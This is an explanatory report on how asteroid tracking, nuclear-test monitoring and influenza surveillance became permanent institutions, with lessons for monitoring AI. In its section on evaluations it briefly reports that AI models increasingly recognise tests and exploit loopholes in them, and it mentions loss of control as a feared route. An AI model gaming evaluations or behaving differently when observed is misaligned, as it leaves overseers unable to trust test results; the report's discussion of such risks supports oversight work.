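# Why some catastrophic risks acquire permanent monitoring institutions and what AI would need

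## What is a permanent monitoring institution?

A permanent monitoring institution continuously collects data on one kind of danger, has no set end date, and reports its findings through a set procedure. Weather services and earthquake observatories are examples. A few such institutions watch for catastrophes or the steps that lead to them. Three of these, for asteroids, nuclear tests and epidemics, have run long enough to show what a similar institution for artificial intelligence (AI) might need.

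NASA, the US space agency, pays observatories to search for near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. It set up an office to manage this work in 2016, according to its *Planetary Defense Coordination Office*. NASA also coordinates an international network that passes warnings to the United Nations and other space agencies. The International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that listen and sample for signs of nuclear explosions. CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the system, is preparing for a 1996 test-ban treaty that has still not entered into force. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Influenza has had its own laboratory network since 1952, which now includes 160 laboratories in 130 countries, according to *Expanding the Global Influenza Surveillance and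 Response System* (2025) from the World Health Organization (WHO). Separate international rules require governments to tell WHO about outbreaks that might spread across borders.

### Monitoring, assessment, verification and response

Four kinds of work are often called monitoring. The first, monitoring in the strict sense, is continuous data collection. CDC, the US public health agency, describes disease surveillance as systematic and ongoing, and includes analysing the data and delivering them to people who can use them. Continuity matters because a monitor learns to recognise alarming signals largely by recording ordinary ones. Radioactive xenon, a gas that a nuclear explosion can release, is always present in the air in varying amounts, so CTBTO has to know the usual level before it can recognise an unusual one. In 2025 it ran three transportable detectors in Japan to measure that usual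 level. This work is useful even in a year without an explosion, though funders may not see it that way.

Assessment is periodic. Somebody gathers what is known up to a certain month, weighs it and publishes a summary. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is of this type: a synthesis of existing research, now in its second edition, with guidance from more than 100 experts. (In public health "assessment" has a wider sense, and CDC counts surveillance as one element of it. The narrow sense is the useful one for telling institutions apart.)

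Verification means checking whether a state or a company is keeping a promise or following a rule. It needs monitoring data, a text to compare the data with, and somebody to judge compliance. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow show that states can detect an activity and still disagree about whether it is allowed. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that each side monitored the other with its own satellites, and later with data exchanges and inspections as well, then decided for itself whether the other was complying. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed early-warning radars of this type only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and the American government concluded that this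 one broke the rule. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site anyway. More satellite pictures could hardly have settled that argument. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

Response is whatever people then do about the danger. For asteroids, warning and response planning are formally split between two bodies. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group works out what space agencies could do about an incoming object. In disease control, WHO does some of both. It determines, with advice from outside experts, whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, and if so it recommends measures for governments to carry out.

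Governments do not accept all four at the same speed, and monitoring can run for decades before the verification that justified it. CTBTO (2025) describes the test ban's monitoring stations as one part of a verification regime that also includes a consultation process, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures. The stations already send data to Vienna every day, but inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so at the end of 2025 the inspectors were still preparing for a field exercise.

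### Four tests of permanence

Four features help to identify a permanent monitoring institution: a mandate without an end date, a recurring budget line, staff who collect data continuously, and a written procedure for raising an alarm. These criteria are useful because many bodies look permanent in the year they are founded.

A statute is the plainest kind of mandate. Asteroid tracking has one, and NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists the chapter of the US Code on near-Earth objects first among its governing documents. Governments created the test-ban treaty's preparatory commission in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. Its mandate is odder because it ends when the treaty enters into force, but no date is set for that, so the commission qualifies as permanent somewhat by accident.

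When a recurring budget line comes up for renewal, more of the burden of argument falls on those who want to cut it, whereas when a grant runs out, the people who want the work to continue must find new money. CTBTO had a budget of $139.3 million for both 2025 and 2026, and its member states fund it through assessed contributions, which each state is required to pay. A flat budget buys less as prices rise, so a body can have recurring funding and still be short of money.

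The third test is whether collecting the data is somebody's ongoing job. CTBTO employed 325 people at the end of 2025, about two thirds of them in work related to verification. The institution need not employ the collectors itself. The University of Hawai'i operates telescopes that NASA pays for, and national laboratories do much of the influenza network's work. That network processes more than 12 million samples a year, according to PreventionWeb's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm*.

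A real alarm from the asteroid network shows the fourth test most clearly. The network's rule is to warn of any predicted impact with a probability above 1% if the object is more than 10 metres across. That 1% is an alert threshold, the level of a measured signal at which a monitor must warn somebody. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) reconstructed for NASA the first formal warning that a real object triggered under this rule. A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid on 27 December 2024. A month later, three centres that calculate orbits independently of each other agreed that its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. On the evening of 28 January, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defense officer, notified the agency's leadership and, one minute later, officials across the US government. The United Nations and the mission planning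 group received formal notice the next evening.

A new administration had taken office eight days earlier, with staff who did not know the procedure. According to Borzych, this caused only a small difficulty in finding out whom to contact. The estimated probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was back below 1% two days later. NASA's directive gives its office broad discretion over when to send the required notices, but nobody first had to debate whether a 1% chance was worth mentioning.

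Disease control has a comparable rule. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute an international emergency. Under the milder test-ban procedure, CTBTO sends data and analyses to the signatory states, which decide for themselves whether there has been a nuclear explosion.

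A commission can do its job well and meet none of these tests. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models and then convened a working group to write a policy framework, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The group's task ended with its final report in June 2025, and it required no continuous collection of data and no rule about whom to warn. One of the group's priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, was incident reporting, a channel through which developers tell the government when something has gone wrong. A group that has finished its report cannot staff such a channel. The act that followed gave that job to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

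The *International AI Safety Report* comes closer. It has a secretariat, the backing of many governments and a second edition, and it may well continue for years. But it fails the third test because it depends on what others choose to study and publish.

### Frontier models, training compute and evaluations

An AI model here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the system turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights by running huge quantities of data through the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

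A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Lawmakers prefer a definition based on something they can count. California's act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including those in later rounds of training. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to complete that many. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can work out before training starts whether it will cross it.

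Compute measures the effort that goes into a model, though, and the model's abilities can grow in other ways. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. That extra computing power does not count towards the 10^26 threshold. California's legislature seems to have expected the threshold to become outdated, since the act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting no later than January 2027.

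An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It might be a set of hacking problems, or questions on how to culture a virus, with a scoring method that the testers fix in advance. Evaluations are the nearest thing AI has to a telescope or a seismometer, but a model, unlike an asteroid, can behave differently when it is observed. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

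### The feared routes to catastrophe

People who worry about AI catastrophes mostly have one of three routes in mind. The first is misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that the models would help, and obstacles outside the model, such as obtaining materials, may still stop an attacker.

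A different fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of its developers and users and they cannot stop it. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the same report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the judgement at the start of 2026 was that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Because the field moves so fast, this judgement needs frequent updating.

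AI can also cause harm by failing in critical systems. A model that helps run a hospital or a power grid can make a mistake without anyone intending harm or the AI pursuing aims of its own. The danger grows with the use of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, because people have fewer chances to step in before an error does damage.

These categories are not standard. Bengio and colleagues group loss of control with ordinary unreliability under malfunctions. They also add a class of systemic risks, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes as broader harms to society from widespread use. The California act is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a frontier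 model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition excludes a plain malfunction in a power grid, even one that kills many people, so a monitor that took its remit from the act would have no reason to look for such malfunctions.

The likelihood of these outcomes is disputed. Some AI risks have already caused documented harm, while Bengio and colleagues describe others as uncertain but potentially severe. They say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Part of the disagreement is about how fast the technology will advance. Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate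 dramatically. Three centres could each calculate a probability of disaster for asteroid 2024 YR4 and compare answers, but there is no agreed method for doing that with loss of control over AI.

The severity of a risk cannot fully explain whether governments set up a permanent institution to monitor it. Nuclear war between the United States and Russia is among the gravest dangers, but Podvig and Woolf point out that the two countries' arms treaties never created an autonomous organisation to collect data. Each side relied on its own satellites and on commissions where the two could meet and discuss disputes. By April 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, described the challenges to nuclear arms control as unprecedented. Nuclear test explosions do far less harm than a war would, yet they are monitored by a staffed network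 of almost 300 certified stations. Why did asteroids, nuclear tests and influenza acquire permanent monitors when other catastrophic risks did not?

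## How did asteroid tracking become a funded programme?

Congress began giving NASA instructions on asteroid tracking around 1990, but substantial funding did not begin until after 2010.

Early calls in Congress to search for asteroids followed events in space, according to *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, a 2023 analysis by Casey Dreier, head of space policy at The Planetary Society, an advocacy group. In 1989 the asteroid 4581 Asclepius passed close to Earth, and a year later Congress ordered the Spaceguard study on how to search for such objects. In 1994 comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and a House bill called for a survey of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across. In 1998, the year the impact films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact* came out, NASA started its survey on about $4 million a year. The budget barely changed for the next twelve years.

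In 2004, astronomers discovered Apophis, an asteroid about 335 metres across, and briefly put its chance of hitting Earth at 2.7%. NASA received its most demanding instruction the following year, when the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act gave it until 2020 to detect 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres in diameter. The act also added asteroid detection and warning to NASA's purposes in law, giving the agency the permanent mandate it still works under. NASA missed the deadline and had found only about 45% of these objects by April 2025, according to an audit by its Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

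In the United States, Congress assigns tasks to agencies in one kind of law and funds them in another, which it passes each year. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that Congress specified no funding for the 2005 mandate. For the next five years the search ran on less than $4 million a year, about 0.02% of NASA's spending and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

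### Where the money came from

By Dreier's count, NASA's spending on planetary defence rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, roughly a 42-fold increase. The case for looking was no different in 2023. Everybody already knew that a large impact would be a disaster, so Dreier looked for the cause in budget politics, comparing what the White House requested each year with what NASA received. (A US fiscal year begins in the previous October.)

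| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Received ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |

The first jump was in the budget request for 2011. In 2009 a review committee had judged Constellation, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, unsustainable, and had suggested an asteroid as a possible destination instead. In the 2011 request, the White House cancelled Constellation and proposed a fivefold increase for asteroid observations, describing the asteroids as possible "destinations and resources" for exploration. The second jump, for 2014, accompanied the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon so that astronauts could visit it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid,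 and gave this as a reason for doubling the search budget.

The third increase had a more local cause. The Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was a spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to change its orbit. Congress started paying for it before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier attributes this to the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed the mission and was about to run out of planetary spacecraft to build. The laboratory courted members of Congress and NASA officials, and Maryland's congressional delegation probably helped.

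NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office opened in January 2016, although Dreier dates it to 2019, when planetary defense also had its own line in the planetary science budget. The earlier date, if anything, helps the argument. The White House requested $50 million for the year the office opened and the same for each of the next two years, and tripled the request only when it included a spacecraft.

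Dreier sums up the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". The first claim is hard to test because a list of notable events leaves out the close passes that had no political effect. An explosion over Russia looks like a counterexample to the second. On 15 February 2013, an object 18 metres across blew up above the city of Chelyabinsk with the force of about 30 atomic bombs, injuring more than 1,000 people. The asteroid budget doubled in the fiscal year that began that October.

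The order of events counts against this explanation. Dreier notes that the White House had already settled its request for 2014 when the object arrived, so the explosion cannot have prompted the request. It could still have made Congress more willing to pay. Congress granted the whole $40.5 million, after giving NASA little more than a third of the request for 2011. But it had also granted the full request for 2012, before the Chelyabinsk explosion, so the explosion explains little about the funding.

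A better rival explanation is a report published in early 2010 by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. It set out what larger budgets would buy, and the 2011 budget request cited it alongside the plans for astronauts. Dreier accepts that the report helped make later growth possible, and says the same of studies ordered by Congress. So mandates may have led to funding after all, but through studies and several years late. Two jumps in one agency's budget are too few to separate these causes.

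Dreier also argues that growth came mainly at NASA's request, but the record since 2017 supports this less clearly. Congress gave more than the White House requested in 2017, 2018 and 2019. For 2023, the White House requested $39.9 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids, and Congress provided at least $90 million, according to the Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*. The same group, which lobbies for the telescope, complains that Congress had approved $142 million a year earlier and NASA had not let the project spend most of it.

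NEO Surveyor is also the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that asteroid tracking grows by serving other aims. Under its earlier name, NEOCam, it competed repeatedly for a place among NASA's science missions and never won one, because its main purpose was to find dangerous objects. It moved forward once planetary defence had its own budget line. Support from Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA, also helped to break the deadlock in 2019, according to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. The telescope was needed to meet the survey target set in 2005 rather than to support astronauts. In 2020 the Inspector General recommended that NASA ask for money to complete that survey, and NASA agreed and committed funds in fiscal year 2023. The mandate had gone unmet for seventeen years, but because it was already law, the telescope's supporters could use it to justify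 the project.

Monitoring also grew less than the totals suggest, because most of the money bought spacecraft. DART accounted for $98 million of the $157 million in 2019. The programme that pays for ground-based telescopes and the people who calculate orbits received $40.5 million in 2014 and $41 million in 2025, although it received more in some of the years between. The two figures may not cover exactly the same activities, but if they are roughly comparable, the recurring budget for monitoring was smaller in 2025 than in 2014 after inflation.

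### The 2025 audit and the new telescope

NASA's Inspector General credited the agency with progress. The share of large near-Earth objects that NASA had found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, and the number of known near-Earth objects of all sizes passed 38,000. But in May 2025 the coordination office had only one full-time civil servant, a contractor and some part-time staff, together equivalent to about three full-time employees, not counting the astronomers and orbit specialists whom NASA pays elsewhere. In 2014 the auditors had found a single executive running the whole programme. NASA officials used that audit to justify creating the office, but eleven years later the Inspector General judged that the situation was much the same.

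The trouble is partly that the office belongs to NASA's science directorate, which spends most of its money on exploratory missions to answer scientific questions about planets. Looking for dangerous asteroids is applied work, which tends to lose when it competes with exploratory work for the same funds. The National Academies, which include the National Research Council, warned of this disadvantage in 2019.

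People inside NASA knew about the problem too. In July 2023 its policy office drafted a critical review of how the agency organised planetary defence, but never released it because the office expected resistance from the leadership. NASA announced in March 2025 that it was closing the office. In September 2023 the planetary defence staff wrote their own review, which asked for a deputy and a more senior rank for the officer in charge, but it had led to no changes by January 2025. The auditors thought attitudes were improving, however, and NASA fully or partly accepted all six of their recommendations.

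Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle, since asteroid monitoring had wide support and still lacked staff. In a 2023 survey that the auditors cite, six in ten Americans said it should be a top priority for NASA.

Irregular funding made NEO Surveyor more expensive. The project team expected to need $174.2 million in fiscal year 2023 but received $90 million. Engineers put off work on the spacecraft to continue with the riskier instrument, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the project, had to renegotiate its contracts. That alone added $136 million. Overall, the estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the planned launch slipped from 2026 to no later than June 2028.

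NEO Surveyor will search the sky close to the Sun, where observatories on the ground have the most difficulty. The objects most likely to hit Earth often appear there because they follow nearly circular orbits much like Earth's, as sorae's *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026) explains from NASA's material. A sunshade about six metres long will let the telescope point to within 45 degrees of the Sun. It will detect the infrared light that asteroids give off as heat, so it will find dark objects that reflect little sunlight. Infrared also gives a better measure of size, since in visible light a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one.

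The Japanese space news site reported in November 2026 that NASA now plans to launch the mission in September 2027 at the earliest. The mission must find at least two thirds of the dangerous objects larger than 140 metres within five years, and aims to find 90% within twelve. On that schedule, NASA would meet the target set in 2005 around 2040, two decades late.

Funding for asteroid tracking is holding up for now. At a House hearing in 2025, one member called it "a very reasonable question" whether NASA should spend more on asteroid monitoring and defence, according to The Space Review. The White House was then proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 47% for fiscal year 2026, but it spared planetary defence. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defence, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress rejected most of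 the cuts and raised the telescope's share to $300 million, according to Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). The total for planetary defence that year is harder to establish because NASA had still not published its spending plan on 20 April 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

The request for fiscal year 2027 would cut NASA's whole budget by 23% but again fund the NEO Surveyor telescope. In May, AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists, reported that a congressional committee had backed $283.7 million for the telescope. This protection may have little to do with asteroids, since the Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes that missions close to launch kept their money while research lost funding across the board. In 2025, NASA projected that planetary defence would receive $346.3 million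 in 2027 and $81 million in 2028, when the telescope should be in space and the remaining budget would roughly cover watching for asteroids.

### How astronomers rate a threat

Astronomers use two scales to decide which discoveries deserve attention. The Torino scale, which is meant for the public, combines the chance of an impact and the energy it would release into a whole number from 0 to 10. Level 0 means there is no cause for concern, and levels 8 to 10 mean a collision is certain. According to Borzych, an asteroid reaches level 1 two or three times a year and usually drops back quickly. Level 3 requires at least a 1% chance of an impact that could cause local destruction. In the past 25 years, only Apophis and 2024 YR4, which prompted the first formal warning, have reached level 3 or above.

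The Torino scale rates asteroid hazards in whole numbers, which can make small disagreements look large. Soon after the discovery of 2024 YR4, the three centres that calculate orbits all put its chance of hitting Earth near 0.05%, and their estimates differed by less than 20%. Two centres rated it level 1, while NASA's rated it level 0.

The Palermo scale is for specialists. It compares the threat from one object with the ordinary risk that something at least as powerful will hit Earth in the meantime:

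PS = log10( P / (f × T) )

Here P is the probability of impact, T is the number of years until the possible impact, and f is the background frequency, the average number of impacts on Earth per year with at least as much energy. Astronomers usually estimate f as 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the impact energy in megatons of TNT. A score of 0 means the object is as threatening as the background, −2 means it is a hundredth as threatening, and +1 means it is ten times as threatening.

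Most of the numbers come from the official warning about 2024 YR4, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It gives a 1.3% probability of impact, so P is 0.013. The possible impact was 7.9 years after the date of the notice, 29 January 2025. The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, and 60 metres is a reasonable middle value. The energy also depends on speed, which Borzych gives as 17 kilometres per second at impact, and on density, which is commonly assumed to be 2,600 kilograms per cubic metre.

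These values give an energy of about 10 megatons and a background frequency of about 0.0047 a year, or one such impact about every 210 years. Over 7.9 years, the background risk comes to about 0.037. Dividing 0.013 by 0.037 gives 0.35, and the logarithm of that is about −0.45. On the day of the warning, the chance of this asteroid hitting Earth was about a third of the chance that any other object of its power, known or unknown, would hit over the same eight years.

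The score is sensitive to the asteroid's size. The same observations would give a score of −0.88 for a 40-metre object and −0.03 for a 90-metre one, a sevenfold difference in relative risk. Even at the peak impact probability of 3.1%, a 60-metre object would have scored just under zero.

### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

The International Asteroid Warning Network, which sent the notice, had more than 70 signatories from about 30 countries in May 2025, including space agencies, universities and individual astronomers. Its 1% rule dates back to a 2017 report to a United Nations subcommittee, so the members had agreed on a threshold eight years before they needed it. In 2014, NASA had no official procedure for such warnings.

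In its notice of 29 January, the network described a possible impact zone running from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. Blast damage could reach 50 kilometres from the point of impact. The network said the probability could climb to a few tens of percent in the following months but was more likely to fall below 1% again.

Both possibilities follow from the way astronomers calculate the number. Measurements of an asteroid's position are never exact, so they allow a range of orbits. Eight years ahead, those orbits have spread into a long, thin streak of possible positions. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that streak that Earth covers. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on a streak 980,000 kilometres long and every point on the streak is assumed to be equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. New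 observations shorten the streak. If Earth is still on it when it has shrunk to 410,000 kilometres, the chance rises to 3.1%, even though the asteroid has not changed course. If a few more nights of data then shorten the streak so that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

The impact probability for an asteroid that really was going to hit would rise in the same way at first, but would then keep rising towards 100%. A rise alone is therefore little help in predicting whether an asteroid will hit. Specialists had expected this rise. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told NASA's planetary defense officer that there was a 70% chance of the estimate passing 1%. For most new asteroids the estimate falls from the start, because Earth is near the edge of the streak or soon outside it.

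The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) told the United Nations and the space agencies that the probability of an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 had fallen to 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, five days after its peak. That is about −3 on the Palermo scale. The network's rules require a new notice when a threat falls below the threshold as well as when it rises above it, so the network sent the withdrawal to the same people it had warned.

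Astronomers needed more than 500 observations from at least 63 observatories and other instruments to lower the estimated probability of impact. They had until about April, when the asteroid would be too far away and too faint to see, and it would not return until June 2028. If the probability had still been a few percent by then, governments would have had to wait three years to find out whether they needed to deflect it, or start preparing without knowing.

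Radar could have shown much sooner whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, because it measures an asteroid's distance very precisely. The only suitable radar still working, at Goldstone in California, could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December, before anyone had a reason to point it there. The larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico could have reached it for longer, but it had closed after catastrophic damage. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Borzych that Arecibo would probably have ruled out an impact early on.

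Follow-up work is about to grow. NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as today's telescopes do, and Borzych expects more alarms as a result. Officials at two observatories that do part of this work told the Inspector General's auditors that they had put off maintenance and that this was already affecting their ability to detect and track asteroids. One observatory was still using two old cameras that it needed to replace.

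## How was a network to detect nuclear tests built without a treaty in force?

One government can search for asteroids from its own observatories. Detecting secret nuclear tests is harder because governments that distrust one another have to share data and accept instruments on their territory. Scientists began planning for this in 1958. By the time diplomats finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, scientists had designed the core of its monitoring system and were running a prototype.

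### The Conference of Experts, 1958

Radioactive fallout made nuclear testing unpopular in the 1950s. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Tests in the open air were easy to detect from their debris and noise. A bomb buried deep enough leaves no debris at the surface, so a distant observer can detect it only from the shaking of the ground.

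In July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva, at the Conference of Experts, to work out whether anyone could verify a ban on nuclear tests. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT) in Nevada the year before. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that there was a dispute over how far away this test had been detected. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. After an outcry from scientists, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska that also showed many other signals of similar size that day.

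The delegations disagreed about how many monitoring posts a ban would need. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 and thought that existing earthquake stations could handle underground tests. Two young American physicists wanted to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, which they calculated would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he believed would identify 90% of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a system based on his plan but did not settle what to do about events that remained unexplained. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted to be able to veto inspections.

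Agreement on the science lasted only a few months. New underground tests in Nevada that October led American officials to conclude that Penney's system would be reliable only down to 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear the true number was about zero. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, a trick called decoupling, would weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegates were outraged that the Americans had spent time devising ways to cheat.

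The historian Kai-Henrik Barth writes that Soviet and American scientists in these years disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. The Soviet objections were partly legalistic, but some had substance. For example, of the stations that recorded the two most useful October tests, fewer than thirty were calibrated well enough to measure the size of the explosions.

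### Vela Uniform

The US government responded to these doubts by paying for research. In 1959, a panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended that it spend about $18 million a year on seismology, which until then had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The government spent at that level through Vela Uniform, a programme of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The programme had cost about $450 million by 1970, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

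Vela Uniform paid for 125 standard seismic stations in more than 60 countries. The US government presented them to the host countries as a contribution to basic science and did not disclose their full surveillance purpose. Their earthquake records did help geologists establish how the continents move. The programme also paid for seismic arrays, groups of instruments whose recordings a computer adds together so that a faint signal stands out from the background noise.

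As with asteroids, funding came when a richer part of government needed the data for its own reasons. With or without a treaty, the Pentagon wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing. That need lasted much longer than NASA's interest in sending astronauts to an asteroid.

### Why the 1963 ban left out underground tests

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because most people involved thought seismology could not yet detect violations reliably. More inspections could have made up for weak instruments, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as potential spies. In the last months of negotiations, President Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. The treaty contained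 no arrangements for verification, and each side relied on its own means of detection.

Richards and Zavales argue that government advisers had underrated the science. By the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. But better seismology might not have produced a complete ban. The Senate seemed unlikely to approve one, even with an agreed number of inspections. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that underground testing continued on a large scale, and better instruments would not have changed their position.

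The Joint Chiefs also insisted on better monitoring, which gave the government another reason to keep paying for it. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales attribute the greatest improvements in detection to the practical work of monitoring these explosions rather than to the earlier negotiations.

### The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996

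Experts continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian seismologist who took part, two young Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided after a meeting in July 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts.

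The group's task was to specify an international monitoring system, including its procedures and costs. The system would have a worldwide network of seismic stations, a means of sending their data quickly, and centres to process the data. The group had no authority to negotiate a treaty. American scientists attended the first session, and Soviet scientists joined within a year.

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations. For every signal, each station would send a short list of measurements, such as its arrival time and strength, over the weather services' communication system. It would send the full recording only on request, because recordings were far too large for the telex lines of the time. Ringdal and colleagues, one of whom was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years, consider this design the basis of today's International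 Monitoring System.

The group then tried its ideas out in three worldwide tests, using mainly natural earthquakes:

| Test | What the stations sent | Where scientists processed the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short lists of measurements, mostly over weather-service lines | Experimental centres in several countries |
| 1991 | Lists and full recordings, over high-speed links | Up to four centres: Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
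| 1995 to 2000 | Continuous data | One prototype international centre in Arlington |

More than 50 countries took part in the last trial of the network. The prototype data centre started with seismic data and gradually added other types. Its daily bulletins listed 99,212 events, or about 50 a day. Its engineers transferred the software to Vienna in stages and finished in 2002, so the treaty's own data centre began with a system that had already run for years.

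VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) summarises how Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, explained its success. He credited its long mandate, which kept the work consistent, and its link to the disarmament conference, which gave governments a formal framework for sending experts and paying for stations and tests. He also concluded that scientists can do this preparatory work before governments commit to negotiating.

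This is an insider's view of a single success, but a comparison with 1958 supports the point about time. The Conference of Experts met for less than two months, and its conclusions did not hold up when new data arrived. The later group could take new data into account, and it reworked its design as satellite links replaced telex. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, has explored using the same model for nuclear disarmament, and the model might also suit AI.

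The group could not bring about the treaty by itself. It worked for more than seventeen years before negotiations began in January 1994, after the end of the Cold War. It also depended heavily on American money. The United States had paid to build and run a huge seismic array in Norway. The research institute NORSAR operated the array, and its scientists became central to the group. In April 1976, three months before the group's creation, the Pentagon's research agency announced that its priorities had changed and that it would shrink the array, which went from 22 clusters of instruments to seven.

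### A network that had to be ready first

The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It enters into force only when all 44 listed countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

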